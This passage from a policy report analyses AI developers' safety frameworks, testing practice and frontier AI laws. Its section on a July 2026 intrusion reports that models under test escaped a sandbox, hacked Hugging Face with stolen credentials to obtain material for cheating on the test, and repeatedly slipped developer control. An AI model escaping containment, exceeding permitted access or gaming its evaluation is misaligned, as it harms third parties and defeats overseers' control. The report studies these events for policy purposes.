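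| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, deception, manipulation of people |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, deception |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, deception |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Weapons, cyberattacks, deception, manipulation of people |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No | None |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | No | None |
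| DeepSeek, V4 | No | None |
| Mistral, Large 3 | No | None |

All five developers with a framework published results, and none of the four without one did. But the five differ greatly in how thoroughly they test. Meta reported how Muse Spark performed with and without safeguards and assigned it a risk level. xAI mainly compared Grok 4.1's benchmark scores with those of other models and did not assign a risk level. The reviewers found that no procedure connected xAI's thresholds to its release decisions. A law that made xAI test as thoroughly as Meta could change a good deal without changing the number of developers that publish results.

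The nine developers are not a representative sample of the industry. The index requires at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, and it kept DeepSeek although the company had no model in the top ten at the time of selection. Other companies, including Microsoft and the Korean company Naver, have frameworks too. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

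Developers that publish no results may still run tests. Z.ai ran final safety evaluations on the version of GLM-5 that it released, but gave no details of them. Outsiders cannot tell whether a silent developer has bad results, good results or none. Economists expect buyers to assume that silence means bad results, but that inference is especially unreliable for Chinese developers, which deal with regulators through channels other than public pledges. The Future of Life Institute suggests this may partly explain why they make so few pledges. That explanation does not apply to Mistral, which is French.

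Even the leading developers leave gaps in their testing. None of the nine reported a human uplift trial for its flagship model. These trials are controlled experiments that compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model. Anthropic had run such trials for the earlier Opus 4.6, and an outside laboratory had run one that included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI has not mentioned one since its report on GPT-5. A developer can reasonably skip an expensive trial when a new model is only slightly better than the last, but the developer alone makes that judgment.

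Grades in the index average the judgements of a panel of experts, who could weigh the evidence as they saw fit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, and Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. The facts in the table are a firmer baseline for a regulator than the grades because anyone can check them against the developers' documents.

### How often the promises change

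If developers keep revising their frameworks, a regulator cannot assume that today's practice would continue without a law. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how the commitments in these frameworks change. Zhu collected every public version of 12 developers' frameworks that could still be found and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven of the developers, covering 710 commitments.

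For each commitment in an older version, Zhu recorded whether the newer version kept it, strengthened it, weakened it, dropped it or moved it to another document. A change counted as material if it altered the substance of the commitment, for example by changing who had to act, what triggered the duty, or whether the text used "must" or "may". Zhu then checked whether a reader could learn from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

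Developers weakened, dropped or moved 230 (75%) of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially. They also added 173 commitments. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the 230 make up just under half of all material changes. According to Zhu's counts for individual revisions, developers weakened, dropped or moved about 43% of existing commitments across the 12 revisions, strengthened about 14% and left the rest materially unchanged.

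For 392 of the material changes, including additions, developers published some account of the revision, but they did not clearly announce 252 of these changes (64%). The accounts omitted 118 of the 252 entirely and named the general subject of the other 134 but left out the direction or substance of the change. If a vague mention counts as an announcement, the unannounced share falls to 30%. Developers failed to clearly announce 70% of the changes that loosened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. The overall share did not fall after California began requiring developers to justify material changes in January 2026, but the eight revisions since then are too few to judge the law's effect.

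Anthropic's model Claude did the first round of coding. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries, and other Claude models repeated parts of the work to test reliability. No other person coded entries independently. Two Claude models that recoded a sample of 50 entries agreed closely with the final codes on how each commitment had changed. Their agreement on whether the developer had announced the change was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, so the 75% is more reliable than the 64%. Anthropic's own framework accounted for two of the 12 revisions, which is another reason to want human coders.

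Developers do not always do less when they weaken their written commitments. OpenAI's first framework committed it to "continue to enable external research and government access", while its second leaves outside evaluation to the company's discretion. OpenAI still gave GPT-5.5 to the US and UK institutes and to several private testers, and two of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers singled the company out for testing the broadest range of risks. Outside testing has not visibly decreased so far, but OpenAI could now stop it without breaking a promise.

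Google DeepMind made one of its thresholds harder to check. An earlier version of its framework described a dangerous level of AI research capability as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress from the rates of 2020–2024. The later version removed the doubling example and referred only to "historical rates", though the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A model that doubled the pace of research would clearly have crossed the earlier threshold, but the company could argue that it had not crossed the later one.

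### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3.0 of its framework, adopted in 2026, commits it only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's framework also allows adjustments that depend on competitors, and Google DeepMind and Meta have retreated from earlier commitments to pause.

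There is a reasonable case for this change. A developer that stops alone loses customers and staff, and the public is little safer if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model a month later. The danger moves to another company, much as pollution can move to places a regulation doesn't cover. But if every developer reasons this way, none will stop, even though each may be willing to if the others do. One reviewer for the index argued that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

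Zhu counted 86 material changes in version 3.0. Anthropic weakened, dropped or moved 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. It explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments, but the explanation omitted that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards. Anthropic published marked-up copies of five of its seven revisions, but not of this one, which was the largest.

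Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had a durable alternative. That is a fair description of the promises to pause, but testing has expanded in some respects. Meta ran more evaluations than before, and Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation and the use of models inside the company. These developers nonetheless promise less than they did about what they will do if a model is dangerous. A regulator would therefore see the voluntary baseline rising if it counted evaluations, but falling if it asked whether a bad result would stop a release.

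### When tests changed a release

Test results still influence what developers release. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-deployment tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In 2026, Meta's tests placed Muse Spark at "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons, and Meta released the model after adding safeguards that it judged had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

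In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws without human guidance. The model had found thousands of them across virtually every major operating system and browser, for as little as $50 a run. Anthropic limited access to this capability to invited users, and in June it publicly released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards. A developer that had not tested for this capability could have released the model to everyone in April.

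The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, and the government later restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar way. The department used its export powers rather than a law requiring evaluations. Developers may therefore already be cautious because they expect the government to intervene, and it is hard to separate that motive from concern about their test results.

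These cases cannot show how often developers act on their tests, because developers have more reason to publicise a test that led them to add a safeguard than one they ignored. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos shows that a voluntary test can delay a release, but a developer under more commercial pressure might not make the same choice.

### The pledges of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord on the safety of frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities, including for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. They also agreed to hire an independent external auditor or evaluator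 and to have an independent board committee oversee the process. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

The Future of Life Institute's index covered five of the signatories, all but Nvidia. Those five already had a framework and published test results, so the promise to monitor capabilities probably adds little. Outside auditors and board oversight could add more. In July, the institute reported that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that xAI's framework provided for no audit or oversight body. But under the accord the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so the public may not learn whether a company has kept its promise. The 2023 commitments had the same weakness.

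The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulation arrived. The 2026 accord says that it may make sense to write the measures into law over time, but that the companies will carry them out "Regardless of whether this is required", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Trump had opposed new safety rules and said that AI companies should police themselves. If the companies keep to the accord while federal legislation looks unlikely, that would be some evidence that they are not acting only because they expect a federal mandate. They might still be responding to laws elsewhere, or to public concern after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside their test environments.

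A second pledge followed on 9 November, when French President Emmanuel Macron hosted governments and AI companies in Paris. Developers who signed it promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and create ways to shut them down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. That could make results easier to compare even if developers ran no extra tests, just as a standard county card made restaurant hygiene scores easier to understand.

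According to the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, ten AI companies signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral. Google, Meta, and the US and Chinese governments did not. The French presidency's statement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The Paris call may change Mistral's behavior the most, because by June Mistral had published neither a framework nor any test results for its flagship model. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published both. If Mistral's next major model comes with detailed results, the pledge and European law will both be possible causes.

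## What frontier AI laws add to that practice

A developer can ignore a pledge it has signed without breaking the law. A statute can remove that freedom. It can require the developer to evaluate its models, which sets a minimum amount of testing. It can require the developer to publish its methods and results, which lets outsiders see how much testing it does. Or it can require the developer to follow its own published policy, which makes the policy enforceable but leaves its content to the developer.

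California, the European Union, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models. California and New York mainly require developers to publish a policy and follow it, while the EU requires them to evaluate their models.

### California: a policy of the developer's own choosing

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, meaning those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

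A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The Act defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must follow its framework. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments under the framework, their results, and how far outsiders took part.

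In California, the Act requires an evaluation only while the developer's own framework provides for it. A developer that promises a human uplift trial for every major model breaks the law if it skips one, while a developer that promises only to compare benchmark scores with those of older models can comply fully with much less testing. The first developer can also drop its promise, as long as it publishes the new framework with a justification within 30 days.

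The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

### The European Union: a duty to evaluate

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

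A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signatories write a framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They also have independent evaluators assess each model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the Code, and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show the AI Office by other means that it complies.

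The EU's rules can give its regulator more information than California's regulator gets, though they may give the public less. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral's failure to publish test results by June 2026 therefore doesn't show that it ran no tests or broke European law.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million. If skipping a test let this developer release a model a week early and earn an extra $30 million, a single $1 million fine in California would not outweigh the gain, but the maximum European fine would. California could allege several violations, and a public finding of illegality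 might harm the developer more than the fine. Even so, the difference between the maximum fines matters most when a developer is under commercial pressure to skip a test.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law. The signed Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

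New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. New York also created an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and set maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, it requires a developer to describe its evaluations and carry them out as described.

| Regime | Threshold for the main duties | Evaluation required by law? | Maximum penalty |
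|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Only if the developer's framework promises it | $1 million per violation |
| EU, AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Yes | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Only if the developer's framework promises it | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois followed with SB 315. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, Ziosi (2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53.

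What each of these laws adds depends on which laws came before it, just as what a critical habitat designation adds depends on whether the species is already listed. A large American developer that sells in Europe already had to evaluate its models when SB 53 took effect, so California mainly added public reporting. When New York's law takes effect, the baseline will include California's, and the same developer will face a shorter deadline and another regulator. Illinois adds something for that developer only where its law goes beyond the others. If Congress or a court struck down California's law, New York's would add much more.

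### The duties set against existing practice

The table compares the main duties with what leading developers did before the laws took effect, or still do where no law applies.

| Duty | Did leading developers already do it? | What the laws change |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities before release | Yes | **Content:** the EU requires state-of-the-art methods. California and New York enforce whatever the framework promises. |
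| Publish a framework | Yes, 12 developers had | **Coverage:** a large developer can no longer withdraw its framework, and new entrants above the threshold need one. |
| Follow the framework | Outsiders often could not tell | **Penalty:** a breach can lead to a fine. |
| Publish test results at release | Usually, but sometimes weeks late | **Timing:** California requires a summary by the day of release. |
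| Explain changes to the framework | Unevenly | **Timing:** California allows 30 days for a justification. EU signatories owe the AI Office a changelog. |
| Use outside evaluators | Often, on terms the developer set | **Outside checking:** the EU Code expects them. California only requires developers to disclose their role. |
| Assess risks from internal use | Some did | **Outside checking:** California requires regular summaries for its emergency services office. |
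| Report serious incidents to the government | No general system existed | **Timing and coverage:** deadlines apply, but only to incidents that meet the legal definition. |

Late reporting was a weakness of voluntary practice. In 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. A regulator can check whether a report is on time by comparing its publication date with the model's release date. But California's definition of deployment excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a developer could argue that an "experimental" release doesn't count.

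A disclosure law could change the most for developers that have published no test results, such as Z.ai and DeepSeek. But the state laws don't apply to models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and they exempt developers with modest revenue from the main duties. California would also struggle to enforce its law against a company with few assets or staff in the United States, and the developers it can most easily reach already publish. The EU has a better chance of changing what the other developers do, because its threshold is lower, it has no revenue condition, and it controls access to its market.

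California's law adds least to outside checking. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is a serious limit, because a developer can truthfully publish the results of a weak test.

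### Why California legislated anyway

The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted frameworks as an industry best practice. It also found that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail to protect the public, and that the government and the public needed mandatory, standardised and objective reports to get timely and accurate information.

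On this argument, developers would have published most of the frameworks without the law, and its additional effect is on the quality, consistency and timing of what they publish. The Act delivers only part of this. It sets a deadline and a list of topics, and its ban on misleading statements could make reports more trustworthy, as SEC enforcement may have done for company earnings. But it sets no common tests or reporting format. Each AI developer designs its own report, unlike Los Angeles restaurants, which all received the same kind of card from the same inspectors. Two developers can therefore describe similar models in ways that readers can't compare.

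Many of the law's backers saw it largely as codifying existing practice. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, arguing that it would formalise what Anthropic and many other leading developers already did. It also argued that without a law, competition could push developers to test and disclose less. Americans for Responsible Innovation quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

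The bill's narrowing supports this view. SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the new version dropped a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, which critics had called technically infeasible. It also dropped the Attorney General's power to make rules, and the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the legislature instead. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, also gave up mandatory third-party audits. In February 2026 he predicted that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

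Wiener thought it too early to judge the law after one month, but argued that developers' opposition showed it was "actually doing something". That is weak evidence, because a company may oppose a law over compliance costs or fear of stricter laws to follow, not only because it would have to behave differently. Anthropic's support is equally ambiguous, since a law that changes little for a company may still constrain its rivals.

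The argument that a law prevents backsliding is stronger, but SB 53 prevents only some kinds. A large developer can't legally abandon its framework or stop publishing test results, but it can weaken the framework's commitments. After the Act took effect, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with a looser one. The Act required Anthropic to explain the change but did not prevent it.

Making promises enforceable could even encourage vaguer ones, because the Attorney General can check whether a model met a promised numerical pass mark but not whether its testing was "appropriate". Zhu found that developers repeatedly removed numbers from the thresholds in their frameworks. Some of those changes came before SB 53, and developers may have had technical reasons for them, so the law is only a possible cause. But requiring developers to keep their promises creates this incentive unless the law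 also sets a minimum for what they must promise.

The Carnegie report defends SB 53 on different grounds. It describes a dilemma for policymakers in which early rules may entrench bad policy but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. By making companies disclose evidence and letting public bodies check it, SB 53 could improve later laws even if it does little to change current testing. This counts as additionality only if the state receives information that companies would not otherwise have given it. The report also calls for stronger evaluation and better incident reporting. Several of its authors have professional ties to the subject, including one who now works for California's emergency services office and another who now works for Anthropic.

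### Anthropic's second framework

The clearest evidence of SB 53's effect is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025, just before the law took effect. It is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework Anthropic has kept since 2023. Zhu reports that one passage follows the Act's wording on revisions almost word for word, then goes beyond it by promising an itemised changelog. The date and wording make it unlikely that Anthropic would have published the document without the law.

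The document is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic's conduct changed. The company could have written down what it already did, and the tests it reports for its models resemble those it ran before. By July 2026, Anthropic had published four versions and removed the first three from the website that hosted them. Readers can see the changes the company lists but can't check the list against the old texts. Neither federal law nor SB 53 requires old versions to stay available.

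A separate compliance document may also split a developer's promises between two texts. Zhu found that when Anthropic revised its voluntary policy, it moved its commitments on security audits into the compliance framework without mentioning this in its account of the revision. Moving a promise into the document written to satisfy the law could make it easier to enforce. But a company could also keep its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and argue that the law covers only the compliance document.

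Other changes since January 2026 are harder to attribute. Zhu counts 57 commitments that Meta added when it revised its framework that year. The revision came after SB 53 took effect, but Meta was also preparing to release a much more capable model, which gave it good reason to update the framework anyway. A comparison with developers outside the law would help, but most of them have no framework.

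xAI's record suggests that the duty to explain revisions has had limited force. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the company materially changed or added 44 commitments and weakened, dropped or moved 24 of them. Zhu found no published account of the revision. If it was a "material modification" under the Act, which does not define the term, xAI owed the public a justification within 30 days. xAI had given no account of its earlier revisions either, so on this evidence the new duty did not change its practice.

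The duty to follow one's own framework has had an early test. In February 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in violation of its own safety commitments. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and the Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The accusation now carries a possible fine, which it would not have done before 2026, but there is no public sign that the law changed the release.

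### An intrusion below the reporting threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its model GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype in an environment that was meant to have no internet access. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, which summarises the company's preliminary report, the models found a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages and used it to reach the internet. They then used other flaws and stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, and took information that would help them cheat on the test.

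About 700 agents took part in the attack over two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped them, and OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

California officials concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident suggests why. It covers four situations:

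- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody died or was injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The last situation is the closest fit, because the models got around their controls and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But a regulator would also have to find that the models deceived OpenAI rather than merely exploiting a technical flaw, and that the episode showed a greater risk of catastrophe, which would be hard to do within 15 days.

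SB 1047 might have covered the attack, because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and the failure of important controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Officials would still have had to judge whether the risk had increased, but they would not have needed to find an injury or deception. The EU's Code of Practice also treats cyberattacks involving a model as a type of serious incident, with an initial report due within five days, so the same attack might have been reportable in Europe. New York's 72-hour deadline would not apply to an event that falls outside the definition.

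SB 53's reporting duty therefore can't be credited with making the attack public. Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it. The duty's results in other cases are largely hidden, because reports to the emergency services office are exempt from the state's public records law and the office's first anonymised annual summary is not due until 2027. A low count in that summary could mean either that few incidents occurred or that the definition excluded most of them.

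On 22 August 2026, OpenAI called for California to strengthen the Act. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would fill the gap that the attack had exposed. But four days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had expanded its own monitoring and strengthened containment, so the amendment would have required much of what it already did. The amendment would have changed the behavior of competitors with weaker monitoring, and of OpenAI itself if it later cut back its efforts.

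The attack also shows a limit of laws that focus on a model's release. It happened during an evaluation, which such laws encourage or require, and involved a prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. SB 53 does require frameworks to address internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. But the developer decides how to manage that risk, and the safeguards it describes may not work.

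### A lawsuit under older laws

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings its claims under two state laws that are decades older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

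The state argues that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it tested its models and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. Besides Hugging Face, the alleged incidents include access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint also alleges that agents gained administrator-level control of critical systems inside OpenAI.

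According to the state, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS reports that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks on others. This is the largest known disclosure of incidents by an AI developer to a state government, and it came from an investigation by the Attorney General, not SB 53's reporting system.

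The investigation also had limits. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. A broadly defined reporting duty would have given the state some of the information it sought without a subpoena. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. A spokesman said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found, and that the company would keep sharing information with the Attorney General. No court has ruled on the allegations.

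The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, but it could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants an order to stop the conduct and make OpenAI give up any profits from it. Such an order could change how the company tests its models more than a fine would.

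The state could in principle have accused OpenAI under SB 53 of making false statements about catastrophic risk, but it did not bring a separate claim under that law. It probably chose the older laws partly because they don't require proof that a risk reached 50 casualties or $1 billion. The Unfair Competition Law also lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part in the argument.

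If the lawsuit leads OpenAI to contain its models better, the improvement will be due to general law, not California's AI statute, SB 53. General law is therefore part of the baseline for any new AI rule. Without SB 53, OpenAI would still have faced a subpoena, a lawsuit and a possible court order, as well as the loss of trust that led it to tighten its own controls in August. Based on the first year's evidence, SB 53 led to Anthropic's compliance framework and provided the legal basis for the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it did not bring about the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's response to the attack or the state's lawsuit.

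## Whether mandated pre-deployment evaluations would pass the test

California did not have to predict what SB 53 would change. A legislature can require what most firms already do, and courts will usually uphold the law if it has a legitimate purpose. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has to find voluntary standards inadequate only because Congress put that condition in its statute. The California and New York laws and the EU's AI Act have no similar condition. The EU lets a developer argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but a developer can't avoid evaluating a model by showing that it would have done so anyway.

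The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The Under Secretary would have to set the bill's thresholds to cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, so the thresholds would depend on danger rather than on whether the rules would change what developers do. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), mentions no duty to show such a change.

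### Where the question could still arise

An agency would face this question when writing detailed rules. A 1993 executive order requires federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of significant rules, and OMB reviews the analysis. The FRONTIER Act tells the Under Secretary to make rules through public notice and comment, so this review would probably apply. The baseline would include the tests developers already run, their duties in Europe and the accord that six companies signed in September 2026. Executive Order 14192 also tells agencies to offset the added cost of new rules by repealing old ones. The Commerce Department would therefore have a reason to include as much voluntary testing as possible in the baseline, because tests developers already run would add nothing to the rule's cost. That baseline would also shrink the rule's estimated benefits, as it did when officials called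 critical habitat redundant.

The EU treaties limit legislation to what is necessary to achieve its aims. EU judges generally overturn a law on this ground only if it is manifestly inappropriate, so legislators must give reasons for a law but need not estimate its effect. The European Commission's impact assessments compare its proposals with a baseline, but the one for the AI Act dates from 2021, before legislators added the duties for general-purpose models.

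Free speech law could impose a heavier burden, because a duty to publish test results compels a company to speak. The case to watch is a challenge by xAI, now called SpaceXAI, to another Californian law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025. It claimed that the law violated its right to free speech, took its trade secrets and was unconstitutionally vague, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). A federal district court refused to suspend the law. xAI argued its appeal in the Ninth Circuit on 18 November 2026, and the court had not ruled by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

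xAI told the district court that consumers do not care about training data, according to Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, who oppose the lawsuit. This is close to an additionality argument, since publishing information that nobody uses changes nothing. How much it matters depends on the legal test. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that xAI wants strict scrutiny, the test that California's video game law failed. The district court applied an intermediate test, and California wants the most lenient one.

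A broad ruling for xAI could endanger the publication duties in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Under strict scrutiny, California would have to explain why it compels disclosure when its own legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. Under the lenient test, that finding would hardly matter. The duty to run tests is legally safer than the duty to publish them, because it regulates conduct rather than speech.

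### With and without a duty to test

A law that only required developers to test models before release would change little at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, which already do so, but it could change a great deal at a developer that runs no tests. A law that also set a standard for the tests, such as requiring independent review or human uplift trials, could affect the leading developers too.

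The effect of a federal law also depends on the state laws it replaces. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft from June 2026, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft contained many provisions already in state law. The Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, so its effect on those subjects is the difference between the federal duties and the state ones. If state duties lapsed on the day of enactment, the effect would at first be negative, because developers would have a year to publish the framework the Act requires.

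The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, clearly adds to incident reporting. It covers any loss of control of a frontier model, even without the injury that SB 53 requires, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reports. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face.

### Is testing already common practice?

Under the carbon market's common practice formula, a project fails if F is greater than 0.2 and more than three similar plants already operate. The formula can be applied to AI by treating the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index as the plants. N_all is then nine, and N_diff is the number of those developers that do not follow the practice.

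| What the law would require | Developers already doing it | F | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish results of dangerous-capability tests | 5 | 0.56 | Common practice |
| The same, but not counting xAI's weaker testing | 4 | 0.44 | Common practice |
| Obtain an independent review, assuming two developers do | 2 | 0.22 | Passes, because only two do it |
| Run a human uplift trial on the flagship model | 0 | 0 | Passes |

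Mandated pre-deployment evaluations would pass the additionality test if the requirements were demanding, but not if the mandate were only a general duty to test. A useless requirement that no developer follows voluntarily would also pass, so passing is not evidence that a duty is worthwhile.

The CDM would exclude plants already in the scheme. By analogy, an analyst might exclude developers that already have a legal duty in Europe, but that would remove all five that publish results. A count from before the duty began would avoid this problem. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. But EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval that same week, so the companies may have made even these promises in anticipation of a law.

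### Would substantial compliance block the rule?

If AI fell under the Consumer Product Safety Act, compliance with voluntary testing might look high, because the Commission measures compliance by products rather than firms, and the five developers that publish results probably account for most American use of frontier models. But the Commission found compliance of about 90% insufficient for bunk beds.

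A mandatory testing rule would pass the test mainly because no adequate voluntary standard exists. Each developer follows its own framework and can loosen it, whereas every bed maker worked from the same ASTM standard. The 2026 accord sets no common tests. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to a shared standard, but Meta refused to sign it, and its signatories are following it partly to comply with European law.

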